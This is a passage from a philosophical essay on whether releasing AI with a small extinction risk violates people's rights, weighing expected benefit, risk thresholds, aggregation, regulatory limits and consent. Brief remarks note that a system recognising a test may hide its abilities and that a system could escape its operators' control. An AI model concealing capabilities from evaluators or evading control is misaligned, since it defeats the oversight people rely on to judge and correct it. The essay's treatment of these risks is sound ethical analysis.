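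At the invented odds of one in ten thousand, catastrophe would have to be 9,999 times as bad as victory is good before the race became a stag hunt. Restraint may therefore be unstable when the danger is small. But the model includes only the two rivals. If one side gains exactly what the other loses, the gain and the loss cancel when added together, leaving only the danger to everyone. Someone who counts people impartially then has no reason to favour the race unless one side's victory would be better for the world. The US government may believe, perhaps rightly, that its own victory would be better, but the farmer has reason to want a judge with less to gain from the race.

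Even a real and dangerous rival does not justify moving as fast as possible. Bostrom points out that a leading developer can use some of its lead for extra precautions and still finish first. A company four months ahead, for example, could test for three. He thinks leads are currently a matter of months, which is enough for some testing.

### Who bears the loss and who supplies the numbers

Rights theorists object that a total doesn't show who bears the risk and who benefits. The objection is strongest when the disaster would be regional. Suppose a release will save 3,000 lives in California but has a one in ten thousand chance of killing 20 million people in southern Africa. The expected deaths are 2,000, so the total favours the release, even though nobody in danger gains anything from it.

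A defender can answer by giving extra weight to benefits for the worst off, as many economists do. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. But he sets aside the possibility that the country leading AI development will gain more than others. If the benefits mostly stay there, giving the farmer extra weight counts against the release.

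The people who decide may also have unusual reasons to gamble. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the choice, and think these leaders' careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. An ageing founder, for example, could gain profit, fame and perhaps centuries of life, while most of the people who might die would be strangers.

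Defenders of the total view can agree with this, since it shows only that the wrong people are calculating the expected benefit. Jones himself says that the laboratories' actions have huge effects on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Under an impartial calculation, the decision would pass from the founder to someone with no shares in the company.

The inputs are harder to correct, because there is no past frequency from which to estimate the chance that a new kind of AI system will destroy the world. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout caused many deaths. The Californian release also has little room for error. It might save 2.45 million children's lives on average,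 but it stops being worthwhile if the true risk exceeds about 3 in 10,000, roughly three times the engineers' estimate.

A rights theorist also needs to know roughly how likely and how bad the harm is to judge whether a risk is too high to impose, so poor estimates are a problem for both sides. But the total view requires more estimates, because showing that the benefits outweigh the risk also means predicting economic growth, medical discoveries and rivals' behaviour, and choosing a value for γ. The company has an interest in how nearly all of these questions are answered. Independent estimates would help, and a defender of the total view should insist on them before relying on the result.

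### Rights that yield to disaster

Many people think that rights hold against ordinary gains but give way when honouring them would be disastrous. This position, which philosophers call threshold deontology, differs both from treating rights as absolute and from deciding by total expected benefit alone. On this view, an engineer may not open a dam and drown a family to save two other families. But if the dam is about to burst and destroy a city of a million people, and opening it is the only way to save them, many would say the engineer may open it.

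This seems a natural compromise in the farmer's case, and both opponents and supporters of the release can appeal to it. Opponents say that the disaster to avoid is extinction. On their view, respecting the farmer's right also helps to prevent disaster, so there is no reason to override the right. Supporters reply that refusing the release would be disastrous too. Ordinary causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year, and AI might save many of them. Some supporters add that a hostile power might build the system first.

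Neither disaster is certain, so it matters whether the threshold applies to expected deaths or only to deaths that are likely to happen. If expected deaths are enough, the 2.45 million children in the supporters' case may override the farmer's right. If the disaster has to be likely, the one in two chance of saving the children is a better basis for an exception than a remote chance of curing ageing. Under the same rule, opponents could not treat a one in ten thousand chance of extinction as a disaster that meets the threshold, and would have to rely on the farmer's right alone.

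Supporters face a further difficulty if they count ordinary mortality as a disaster that justifies suspending rights. Huge numbers of people have always died of disease and old age. If that were enough to suspend rights, governments would have been allowed to force people into dangerous but promising medical experiments at any time in the past century. Anyone who thinks those experiments would have been wrong has to explain why AI research is different. One answer is that AI's possible benefits are much larger, but then the exception depends on the most speculative number in the calculation.

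An exception for disasters also normally requires that nothing less harmful would work. The engineer may not drown the family if there is time to evacuate them. If a year of testing or a narrower system would keep most of the medical benefit, the company cannot claim that it has to release this system now. Its case would be much stronger if a pandemic were already killing millions of people a week and the system offered the only real hope of a treatment. The farmer's right would then probably give way, and she might well want it to.

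## How large a risk must be to violate a right

The farmer's right can give way to a greater good only if the release would otherwise violate it, but the release will probably never hurt her. According to the Stockholm University research plan *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss the difficulty such risks cause for theories of rights. If any chance of harming someone violates a right, nobody may drive to work or light a gas stove, because either could kill a neighbour. Philosophers call this ban on nearly everything the "paralysis problem". But if only actual harm violates a right, a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs her only if the gun fires.

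Reeves uses an example to show how odd a right against actual harm alone would be. A gunman fires into a crowd with a 99 per cent chance of killing somebody, but misses everyone. A careful hunter, in an area set aside for hunting, accidentally shoots a person. If people have a right only against being shot, the hunter has violated it and the gunman has not. Such a right would also be of little use to the Californian company, which has to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

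The obvious remedy is to forbid only risks above a certain level. Judith Jarvis Thomson considered this and thought the level would be vague. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Reeves quotes, imagines a harpoon gun with a dial that sets the chance that pulling the trigger fires it. Kagan calls a rule that forbids shooting at a person at 73 per cent but allows it at 72 "hopelessly arbitrary", while a rule against every setting above zero would bring back paralysis.

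### A right against every risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) holds that everyone has a right against every risk of harm, however small, but that others may infringe it if the good this does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. In the same way, a starving man may take a pie from a windowsill, but he infringes the owner's right and owes the owner compensation.

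McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad as a certain harm of one unit. A small risk needs only a small benefit to justify it, so people may drive for pleasure. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no benefit would justify exposing someone to very high levels of radiation.

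On this measure, the release burdens the farmer as much as a harm that is sure to happen but is one ten-thousandth as bad as dying. Eight billion people bear the same burden, and McCarthy tentatively thinks that their rights add up to a stronger objection. The benefits of the release would then have to outweigh 800,000 expected deaths, probably by a wide margin. The system might save 2.45 million children on average, about three times that number, but McCarthy doesn't say how large the margin must be.

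The wide margin is one difference between this view and simply adding up expected benefits. Another is that someone who infringes a right should ask first where practical, and may owe compensation. McCarthy accepts that people rarely owe anything for a risk that does no harm. But if the company had to pay for the risk itself, at the American figure of $10 million per life, it would owe each person $1,000, or $8 trillion in all ($10 million × 0.0001 × 8 billion). The philosopher Sune Holm argues that McCarthy's account of compensation brings the paralysis problem back, because few people could afford to drive if they owed something to everyone they passed.

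Other critics say that McCarthy's view trivialises rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast has perhaps a one in several billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against that risk, wanting toast is enough to override it. The farmer could then truthfully say that the company has infringed her right to safety, but she could say the same of any neighbour who lights a stove. McCarthy replies that people probably take small risks to large numbers of people too lightly, and might take them more seriously if they thought of such risks as infringing rights.

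McCarthy also has to explain why people judge some equal risks differently. One man goes for a Sunday drive and has a one in a million chance of killing Jones, who lives beside the road. Another enjoys himself just as much by playing Russian roulette on Jones with a gun that has a million chambers and one bullet. The burden and the benefit are the same in both cases, yet most people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that the second man intends to impose the risk, while the first only foresees it.

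Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and whose acquaintance offers him toast if he plays this kind of roulette on a neighbour. The man wants only the toast, not to endanger the neighbour, but what he does is hardly better than playing for fun. The company likewise doesn't want to endanger the farmer, but that doesn't make the release as innocent as a Sunday drive.

### A right against high risks only

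Fei Song, another philosopher, argues that only a high risk infringes a right. Even a high risk may be permissible if the person exposed to it consents, if taking it prevents a disaster, or if a principle of reciprocity covers it. On this view, making toast infringes nobody's rights, and the farmer's right keeps its importance.

But a right against high risks needs a threshold for what counts as high. Purely for illustration, McCarthy treats a one in 100,000 risk of death as high and a one in a million risk as not high, while Smith tries a threshold of one in 500,000. The risk from the release would be well above either threshold. Holm argues that without an adequate account of the threshold, the paralysis problem seems fatal to any right against risk.

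It is fair to ask for a reason behind the threshold, but asking for an argument that picks out an exact number would be too strict. No argument shows that people become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday, yet most countries still need a voting age. Reeves takes negligence law as evidence that a principled standard is possible. Judges regularly decide that a driver who was texting put a cyclist at risk, even though careful drivers endanger cyclists too, because the law sets an acceptable level of background risk for the road. Reeves similarly holds that an institution violates human rights when it raises the risk to someone's basic interests above an acceptable background level. He adds that moral argument must set this level, not whatever people happen to tolerate.

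Reeves also thinks that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before people are owed protection. This seems right when comparing one person's risk of losing a finger with her risk of dying. The principle is less helpful for extinction, because the farmer's own loss is much the same whether she dies alone or with everybody else. Setting a lower threshold for extinction than for her death alone requires counting the other people who would die.

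A threshold also gives strange results for risks just below it. Smith imagines 100,000 six-chamber revolvers with a single bullet among them. A man picks one at random, points it at his neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is one in 600,000, so under a threshold of one in 500,000 he violates no right. Yet bystanders could surely use force to stop him, and his enjoyment would not excuse him.

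Another problem arises when a risk falls on many people. In Smith's version of an example that McCarthy also uses, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond, his one neighbour faces a one in a thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each face a one in a million chance, and the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). A right against high individual risks forbids him to use the pond but lets him use the river, even though this is far more likely to harm someone. According to Stockholm University, the philosopher Dennis McKerlie made the general complaint that theories of rights imply that a risk should be spread thinly until no individual can object.

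This is a serious gap for many of AI's lesser dangers. If a system has a one in a million chance of giving each of a billion users fatally bad medical advice, about a thousand people will die, although none of them faced a high risk. The gap matters less for extinction, where either everyone dies or no one does. The chance that somebody dies is then the same as the chance that the farmer dies, so the company cannot reduce her risk by spreading it over more people.

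### Risk as a loss of options

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek tries to explain why a risk is bad for someone even if it never causes harm. According to a review on the law website Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks that a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrian he almost hit. For a moment she had fewer safe options, as she would if somebody had laid traps where she might walk, and this reduced her autonomy. If this is right, the release reduces the farmer's autonomy on the day it happens, which would help humanists who base her rights on her ability to run her own life.

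Jotwell's reviewer doubts this view. Suppose a man aims a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at someone eating dinner and pulls the trigger, but it doesn't fire and the diner never notices. Afterwards she can do everything she could do before, so it is hard to say what she has lost. In a reply on the same page, another writer compares a gun that will kill a man if he stays in his chair with a device that will kill him if he moves at all. The device closes off more options, but if he plans to sit there for an hour, the gun is clearly the greater wrong.

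Even if Oberdiek is right about what makes risk bad, the size of the risk still matters. One objection is that if the right is equally strong against every risk, the problem of paralysis returns, and if its strength grows with the probability of harm, Oberdiek needs something like McCarthy's scale (Stockholm University). In his later book, Oberdiek tries to settle how much risk is permissible by using contractarian principles, roughly those that everyone affected could accept (Jotwell).

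### Whether the harm would need explaining

Smith proposes asking how abnormal a harm would be, as well as how probable it is. An outcome is abnormal, in this sense, to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the action itself. If a man dies because someone played Russian roulette on him, his death needs no further explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If he dies because his neighbour made toast, we would also need to explain what happened with the wiring and the smoke alarm, and why nobody put the fire out.

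Smith makes this more exact by ranking the possible ways things could go. The most normal get rank 0, the next most normal rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal cases in which the action leads to the harm, minus the rank of the most normal cases in which the action happens. It is 0 for roulette, however many revolvers there are, and large for toast. Smith then suggests that people have a right that others not act in ways that make the abnormality of harm to them fall below some threshold.

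One reason to accept this is that it fits how people assign responsibility. If a toaster fire kills the neighbour, people put some of the blame on the faulty wiring or the gas leak, but if the gun goes off, they hold the man who pulled the trigger fully responsible, even if the chance of that was one in a million.

Two versions of the Californian release show the difference the proposal makes. In the first, the company's training method produces systems with unpredictable goals, about one in ten thousand of them murderous, and nobody can tell which kind this system is. If it turned out to be murderous, that would need no further explanation, so the company is playing roulette with everyone alive. In the second, people die only if several independent safeguards fail, and each failure would need an explanation. That release is more like making toast, and Smith's right may allow it even though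 the probability of death is the same.

This is an advantage, because the two versions do seem different. But the proposal can also be too lenient. Smith imagines that the river has high fences and penalties for trespassing. Anyone harmed must then have climbed a fence, which needs explaining, so the man who dumps the chemical might not infringe anybody's rights, even if there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody gets hurt. Similarly, a company could forbid its billion users to make weapons and then treat any attack as abnormal, although with that many users it should expect somebody to try. Smith accepts that some people will reject this result. He also mentions that we could recognise a right against highly probable harm alongside the right against normal harm, which would be a safer rule for a technology with so many users.

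### Eight thousand deaths, or a one in a million chance of eight billion

Suppose a company has two possible projects. The first is an AI system with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people and no chance of killing only some of them. The second is a new industrial chemical that will certainly kill 8,000 people at random across the world, none of whom can be identified beforehand. Either way, each person has a one in a million chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates the same expected number of deaths for a new AI model and calls it "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

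Some philosophers judge such projects "ex ante", by each person's prospects beforehand. On this approach, which Smith says Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar defend, a person's complaint against an action weakens as the harm to her becomes less likely. The farmer, like everyone else, then has the same weak complaint against the chemical as against the AI system. The projects don't differ under McCarthy's right either, since a burden depends on harm and probability, which are the same for both.

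Other philosophers judge "ex post", by the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. The company already knows that the chemical will kill 8,000 people, each of whom could complain that she lost her life so that others could have a useful product. The AI system will almost certainly kill no one. On this approach the chemical is much harder to justify.

Vaccination is the strongest example in favour of judging a policy by each person's prospects. Suppose a vaccine is certain to kill eight of eight million children but protects each child from a far more dangerous disease. Someone who looks only at the worst-off victim has to oppose the programme, because nothing the other children gain is as important as a life. But each parent has good reason to want the vaccine.

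Prospects are a problematic measure because they depend on what people happen to know. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) summarises an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers who breathe a toxin that makes a quarter of them ill. Some workers have the bodily features that make the toxin dangerous and some don't, and each is said to face a 25 per cent risk only because nobody has found out which workers have them. Similarly, a company's chemical might be deadly to 8,000 people with a rare gene. If the company tested for the gene, 8,000 identified people would have an overwhelming complaint, whereas if it skipped the test everyone would have a tiny one. A company should not be able to weaken people's complaints by refusing to test.

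No test could identify 8,000 victims of the AI system, because everyone faces the same risk and either everyone will die or no one will, though nobody knows which. An individual right therefore gives us a way to distinguish the two projects, but mostly by providing grounds to condemn the chemical. Under Smith's proposal, too, the chemical infringes the rights of all eight billion people, since it is normal for it to kill somebody and everyone is equally exposed. Whether the AI system does so depends on whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation.

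Many people will feel instead that gambling with the whole species is worse. They may be right, but probably for a reason that gives no individual a complaint, perhaps the loss of all later generations or the fact that nobody would be left to mourn or rebuild. McKerlie thought only rights held by groups could deal with risks to many people at once, and most theories of rights leave no room for group rights. Those who judge by total expected deaths can easily condemn both projects, unless their benefits are very large.

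### How small risks add up

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks the passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks that a company releasing a frontier AI system has an even stronger duty to hold back, although the system may do far more good than saving five minutes, because eight billion lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger, and the company, unlike the driver, has not asked the people it puts at risk.

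He considers a danger of one in 10^30 too small to worry about, since even crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a world disaster by some freak chain of events. But he declines to set an exact limit. He gives great weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one in a million risk, but he doesn't treat them as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

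The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and gives his own as 2 per cent. He would accept that risk because AI might save people from the many other things that threaten humanity. If AI removed none of those dangers, a 2 per cent chance of extinction would mean 160 million expected deaths.

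Aaronson's 2 per cent covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If OpenAI could accept a 2 per cent risk for one model, it could accept the same for the next, and so could Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, humanity has a 49 per cent chance of surviving 35 such releases (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). If each release instead carried the Californian company's risk of one in ten thousand, the total risk would reach Aaronson's 2 per cent after about 200 releases.

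Real risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that every company's safety method has the same fatal flaw, and that the first release would expose it. If humanity survives that release, later ones add no risk, so the total stays at 2 per cent. But each new model is more capable than the last, and a method that worked on a weaker system may fail on a stronger one. A run of safe releases is therefore some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than if every release were alike.

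A right against high risks doesn't protect people from many small risks that add up to a high one. If the threshold is one in a thousand and 50 companies each make a release that carries a risk of one in ten thousand, no company crosses it, yet together they expose the farmer to about five times that much. Steigleder finds the same problem with car exhaust. The fumes from many cars damage people's lungs, although one car's fumes hurt nobody and a single driver who gives up driving changes almost nothing. He concludes that the state has to control such risks, with other states if necessary. The farmer's complaint about the total would then be mainly against the governments that could limit it, and each company could reasonably ask that any limit also apply to its competitors.

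### What regulators accept

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The table lists these limits beside the figures for AI.

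| Figure | Chance of death | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear limit, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in 1,000,000 | One plant for one year |
| British nuclear limit, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | One plant for one year |
| The Californian release (invented) | 1 in 10,000 | One release |
| Aaronson's limit | 1 in 50 | All AI development |
| Häggström's estimate of the actual danger | At least 1 in 10 | AI development at 2025 risk levels |

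The release is at the upper nuclear limit, and a company that made two such releases a year would exceed it. Aaronson's 2 per cent is 200 times the limit. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would still be about ten times the limit each year. Häggström puts the actual danger "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", which is at least a thousand times the yearly limit. That is one researcher's judgment, and he accepts that others can contest it, but he would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI development to meet the standard for a nuclear plant.

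Supporters of AI can say the comparison is unfair because a nuclear plant only makes electricity, which people can get in other ways, while AI might cure diseases. This could justify a higher limit for AI. But AI could also put far more people at risk, which is a reason for a lower limit. If 100,000 people live near a nuclear plant and each has a one in a million chance of being killed by it in a year, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. If an AI system that could kill everyone posed the same risk to each person, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. A regulator who applied the nuclear limit to AI would be treating these two tolls as equally acceptable.

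The nuclear limits also do not establish what people have a right to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that limits of this kind are based mostly on concern for general welfare rather than individual liberties. Still, they are evidence that a government can set a numerical limit and apply it, which weakens the objection that any threshold is too arbitrary to use.

AI companies usually set capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These are levels of ability that trigger particular safety measures. For example, a company might decide that a model able to help a novice make a known virus needs stronger security. This avoids estimating the chance of disaster, but it means the farmer cannot find out how much danger the company thinks is acceptable.

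Many companies also measure "marginal risk", the danger a system adds compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, ten companies can each add a risk of one in 100,000 and truthfully report a small increase, while the farmer's total risk rises to one in 10,000. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one company contributes, but the farmer has more reason to care about the total.

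### When nobody agrees on the probability

The central example is easier than real life because the engineers agree on the size of the risk. Real experts can disagree widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One was more than 99.999 per cent sure that there was no risk of mistreating sentient AI systems, while another feared "a profound moral catastrophe". Disagreements about extinction, which is a different danger, are also hard to settle by experiment.

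In such cases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities, which express how strongly people believe something will happen. The result depends on how one combines them. If three experts put the danger at one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10, the average is about 3.4 per cent and the middle estimate is 0.1 per cent. Both are far above the nuclear limit. A government could therefore decide to stop this release without settling which expert is right, unless its decision depended on whether the danger was 0.1 or 3.4 per cent.

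On Reeves's account of risk, the relevant probability is the one that a competent and reasonably thorough inquiry would reach on the available evidence, so a company or other institution cannot escape its duty by failing to investigate. Courts apply their own tests of foreseeability, but the moral point is similar. His account is less helpful when even a thorough inquiry gives no clear answer. He understands probability as an estimate of how often something happens in a class of similar cases, and it is unclear which class a new kind of AI system belongs to.

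Steigleder counts something as a risk if there is a realistic possibility of harm, whether or not anyone can measure the probability. Smith's question about normalcy can also be answered when the probabilities are unknown, since engineers may be able to say which safeguards would have to fail even if they cannot say how likely the failures are.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the danger is small before a release. He compares their present practice with the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945. Three physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found it very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. Scientists now know that the physicists were right, but the people in charge did not know it then. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly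 wrote that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and called for more research, but it released the model anyway.

A strict burden of proof could bring paralysis back, since nobody can prove that a new medicine or aircraft will never cause a disaster. A more reasonable rule would require stronger evidence as the possible harm gets larger, and require it from whoever is best able to collect it. For frontier AI, that is usually the developer. Häggström doubts that present tests can provide enough evidence, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and a system that recognises a test may hide what it can do. If he is right, a developer may be unable to meet the burden for some systems however much it spends on testing, which the farmer would see as a reason to wait.

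### What the farmer gets in return

Reciprocity, one of Song's three exceptions, helps to explain why people may drive. Each driver endangers the others and gets the use of the roads in exchange. The farmer does not put the Californian engineers at a comparable risk. American and Chinese developers do endanger each other, so reciprocity may apply between them. But it does not justify the risk they impose on the farmer, just as two men who race their cars through a village cannot justify endangering a woman at the roadside by saying that they both accepted the danger.

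Requiring people to impose only equal risks on each other would be too strict. Drivers may pass a toddler's house even though she poses no danger to them, probably because she benefits from traffic too. Lorries bring her food, and an ambulance can reach her if she is ill. Steigleder relies on such benefits when he holds that a permanently dangerous practice is acceptable only if the rights of each person it endangers are better protected than they would be without it. Improving other people's opportunities is not enough. In an emergency, a very good chance of saving others may justify imposing a smaller risk on someone, but it cannot justify a permanent practice of doing so. Saving sick children could therefore not by itself justify one risky release after another.

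The farmer's case might nevertheless pass Steigleder's test. If better weather forecasts saved her harvest often enough to cut her chance of dying in a famine by more than one in 10,000, the release would leave her safer. A reduction of that size would not be hard to achieve for someone as poor as she is. It would be much harder to make up for the 2 per cent chance of death that 200 such releases would impose, especially since the same benefit cannot be counted again for each release.

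Steigleder adds conditions about how risks and costs are shared. Some people may bear more risk than others, but they must have a real chance of leaving the disadvantaged group. The community has to insure the people the practice harms, and those who gain most should pay most of the cost. For AI, this would mean that the companies pay into a fund for victims of accidents and attacks, and that Malawians get a chance to help develop the technology and share in its profits.

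Such a fund could support orphans after an engineered epidemic, but it would be useless after human extinction. Steigleder thinks it may be necessary to accept overly strong precautions against catastrophic risks rather than overly weak ones, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe.

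## Whether consent can make the risk permissible, and whose consent counts

If the farmer had agreed to the risk, its exact size would matter much less. Fei Song counts consent among the exceptions that can make even a high risk permissible. For example, a climber may hire a guide to take her up a mountain where one climber in a hundred dies. Taking her there does not in itself wrong her, though the guide would wrong her if he tied the ropes carelessly or lied about the danger.

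Consent can make a risk permissible because it waives a claim, as when a patient releases her surgeon from the duty not to cut her. Her husband cannot release the surgeon while she is awake and able to answer, because the surgeon owes the duty to her. Her consent also covers only what she agreed to, so a surgeon with permission to remove her appendix may not also take a kidney.

A person's consent to a risk is valid only if she knows roughly what could go wrong and how likely it is. She must also choose freely, so agreement obtained by threats does not count. And she must be able to refuse, which a patient cannot do if her surgeon will operate regardless of her answer.

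The Californian company has not told the farmer about its engineers' estimate. Even if it sent her a letter explaining the estimate, she would not have consented to the risk, because she would have no way to refuse it. In the same way, a landlord does not get his tenants' consent by warning them that he is about to store dynamite in the cellar.

### A veto for eight billion people

Häggström doubts that medicine's rule of informed consent can govern large engineering projects, though he finds it plausible at first glance that a company acts immorally if it risks his life without his informed consent. He cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person affected by a project can veto it, projects that affect many people will never go ahead, but without a veto, Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without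 the right to opt out".

Even a very popular project would fail under the first option. If only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people, some of them perhaps hoping to be paid to change their minds.

The medical rule works because a patient who refuses an operation usually decides only about her own body, and the patient in the next bed can still have one. People cannot each accept or refuse a catastrophic AI risk only for themselves, so anyone who vetoes the release decides for everybody, as does the company if it goes ahead. The decisions differ because the release endangers other people, while a veto leaves them as they were. But a mother whose child has malaria might object to a stranger's veto over a system that could discover a better drug.

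Häggström suggests that the closest precedent in the literature may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examined the problem of consent to it in 2016. In one proposal, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A single country could do this, and it might shift rainfall, helping some farmers and ruining others. A maize grower in Malawi could not opt out of the new weather, so people who wanted a cooler planet could not have one without imposing it on her.

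The comparison is useful, but it makes the AI company's conduct look better than it is. A government could begin with a few particles, study the results and stop early if they were bad, whereas the company might have no chance to correct a mistake if its system escaped its operators' control.

Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense is the wrong standard, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population. He thinks they need it even if nobody dies, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In August 2025, he judged that neither condition had been met.

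Unlike a patient who consents, a woman who votes against the release and loses has not waived anything, even though the group has consented. She may still have good reason to accept the result, because her vote counted as much as anyone else's and her side can try again at the next election. The second reason is much weaker when the decision might leave nobody alive to vote again.

### Consent by use and consent that people would give

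Companies often treat use of a product as agreement to its terms. Suppose the farmer's nephew installs an app that uses the Californian system to identify maize diseases, and accepts its terms. He has perhaps accepted the risk of bad advice, but not a one in ten thousand chance that everyone dies, because the company never mentioned it. He would also have faced that risk without using the app.

David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century against the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He wrote that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on board a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. The nephew is in a similar position because he cannot move anywhere that a catastrophe could not reach. His tap on the screen also could not waive his aunt's claim, even if it waived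 his own.

A defender of the release might say instead that the farmer would agree if someone asked her. Doctors rely on this kind of reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash. They cannot ask the patient, they have to act quickly, and the operation is for her own good. The company, by contrast, has time to ask the farmer, and it would profit from assuming that she agrees.

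Someone who would have agreed to something has not normally given permission for it. A man's neighbour may not take his bicycle and leave £50 in its place just because he would have sold it for that price. What people would accept is better understood as evidence that an arrangement is reasonable. Supporters of total expected benefit can use an argument of this kind, the imagined agreement between the farmer, the engineer and the child with malaria, to defend small risks. It might show that she ought to accept the release without showing that she has accepted it.

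The evidence here is also weak, because Häggström and Decker only guess at what people would accept, and their guesses conflict. Imagined consent can cover more people than any other substitute for actual consent, including both the farmer and a man living under a dictator, but only because it doesn't require asking any of them.

### Consent by governments and voters

Malawi's government could be asked to agree on the farmer's behalf. It could hire experts to check the engineers' estimate and bargain for safeguards that she could not obtain alone. Malawians elect their government, so it has some standing to speak for them, and states regularly accept shared dangers by treaty. If it had studied the risk, debated it in parliament and been free to refuse, its agreement would count significantly toward making the risk permissible.

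The weight of a government's consent would still have limits. A government that needs foreign aid to pay its nurses may not be free to refuse a request from the United States. People also appoint agents for particular purposes, so an estate agent with authority to sell a house may not sell the owner's car. Similarly, winning an election on schools and fertiliser prices does not plainly authorise a government to accept a chance of everyone's death.

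Consent by government fails more completely for a shopkeeper in Eritrea, which has held no national election since it became independent in 1993. Rulers whom nobody chose are poorly placed to give up their subjects' claims, just as a kidnapper cannot sign a hospital's consent form for his hostage. But insisting on another person's protection takes much less authority than waiving it, so Eritrea's government might validly object to the release even if it could not validly approve it.

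A vote in the United States would not count as consent from either of them. Suppose AI risk dominated an American election, the voters were as well informed as Häggström wants, and a majority chose a candidate who promised to allow the release. Americans who voted the other way might have to accept the result, but Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. The vote would not bind the others, just as a town's vote to let a tannery discharge waste into a river does not bind the village downstream.

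An American vote would still be better than a decision by the company alone, because it would include millions of people who own no shares in the company. Many of them would want safeguards for their own sake, and those safeguards would also protect the farmer, as they would under Beitz's model.

### A decision by the whole world

Only a global decision could include both the farmer and the shopkeeper. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once seemed to accept this. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes a 2016 interview in which he said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI never did so. Truthdig lists OpenAI's directors as mostly current and former executives, along with a retired American general and a computer scientist. It calls building superintelligence without public permission a form of tyranny.

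Governments could decide whether to accept the risk by a vote at the United Nations, where Malawi has the same single vote as the United States. Eritrea has one too, but its president would control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes a treaty that states would decide on between themselves. It acknowledges that the treaty would forgo some beneficial AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though it claims the present course creates more. People with no vote would therefore bear some of the harms of caution as well, but their complaint would be weaker, because nobody needs other people's consent to refrain from endangering them.

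A global referendum would give each adult one vote, but it would be slow, and unelected governments could control what their people heard beforehand. An assembly drawn by lot would be easier to inform because its members could hear from engineers and from one another before deciding, but the shopkeeper would have to trust strangers to consider people in his position. If it had 1,000 members, it would include about 42 Americans, two or three Malawians and probably no Eritreans.

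No such body exists, and even a good one would provide collective authority, not the individual waiver that a surgeon obtains from a patient. Collective authority might still be the most that anyone can reasonably ask for when a risk is indivisible.

### Being at somebody else's mercy

Suppose the company releases its system, no catastrophe follows, and the farmer lives to be ninety. Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) gives a reason to think the company may still have wronged her. The paper begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son, though the cars never injured the family. The father told a reporter, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test.

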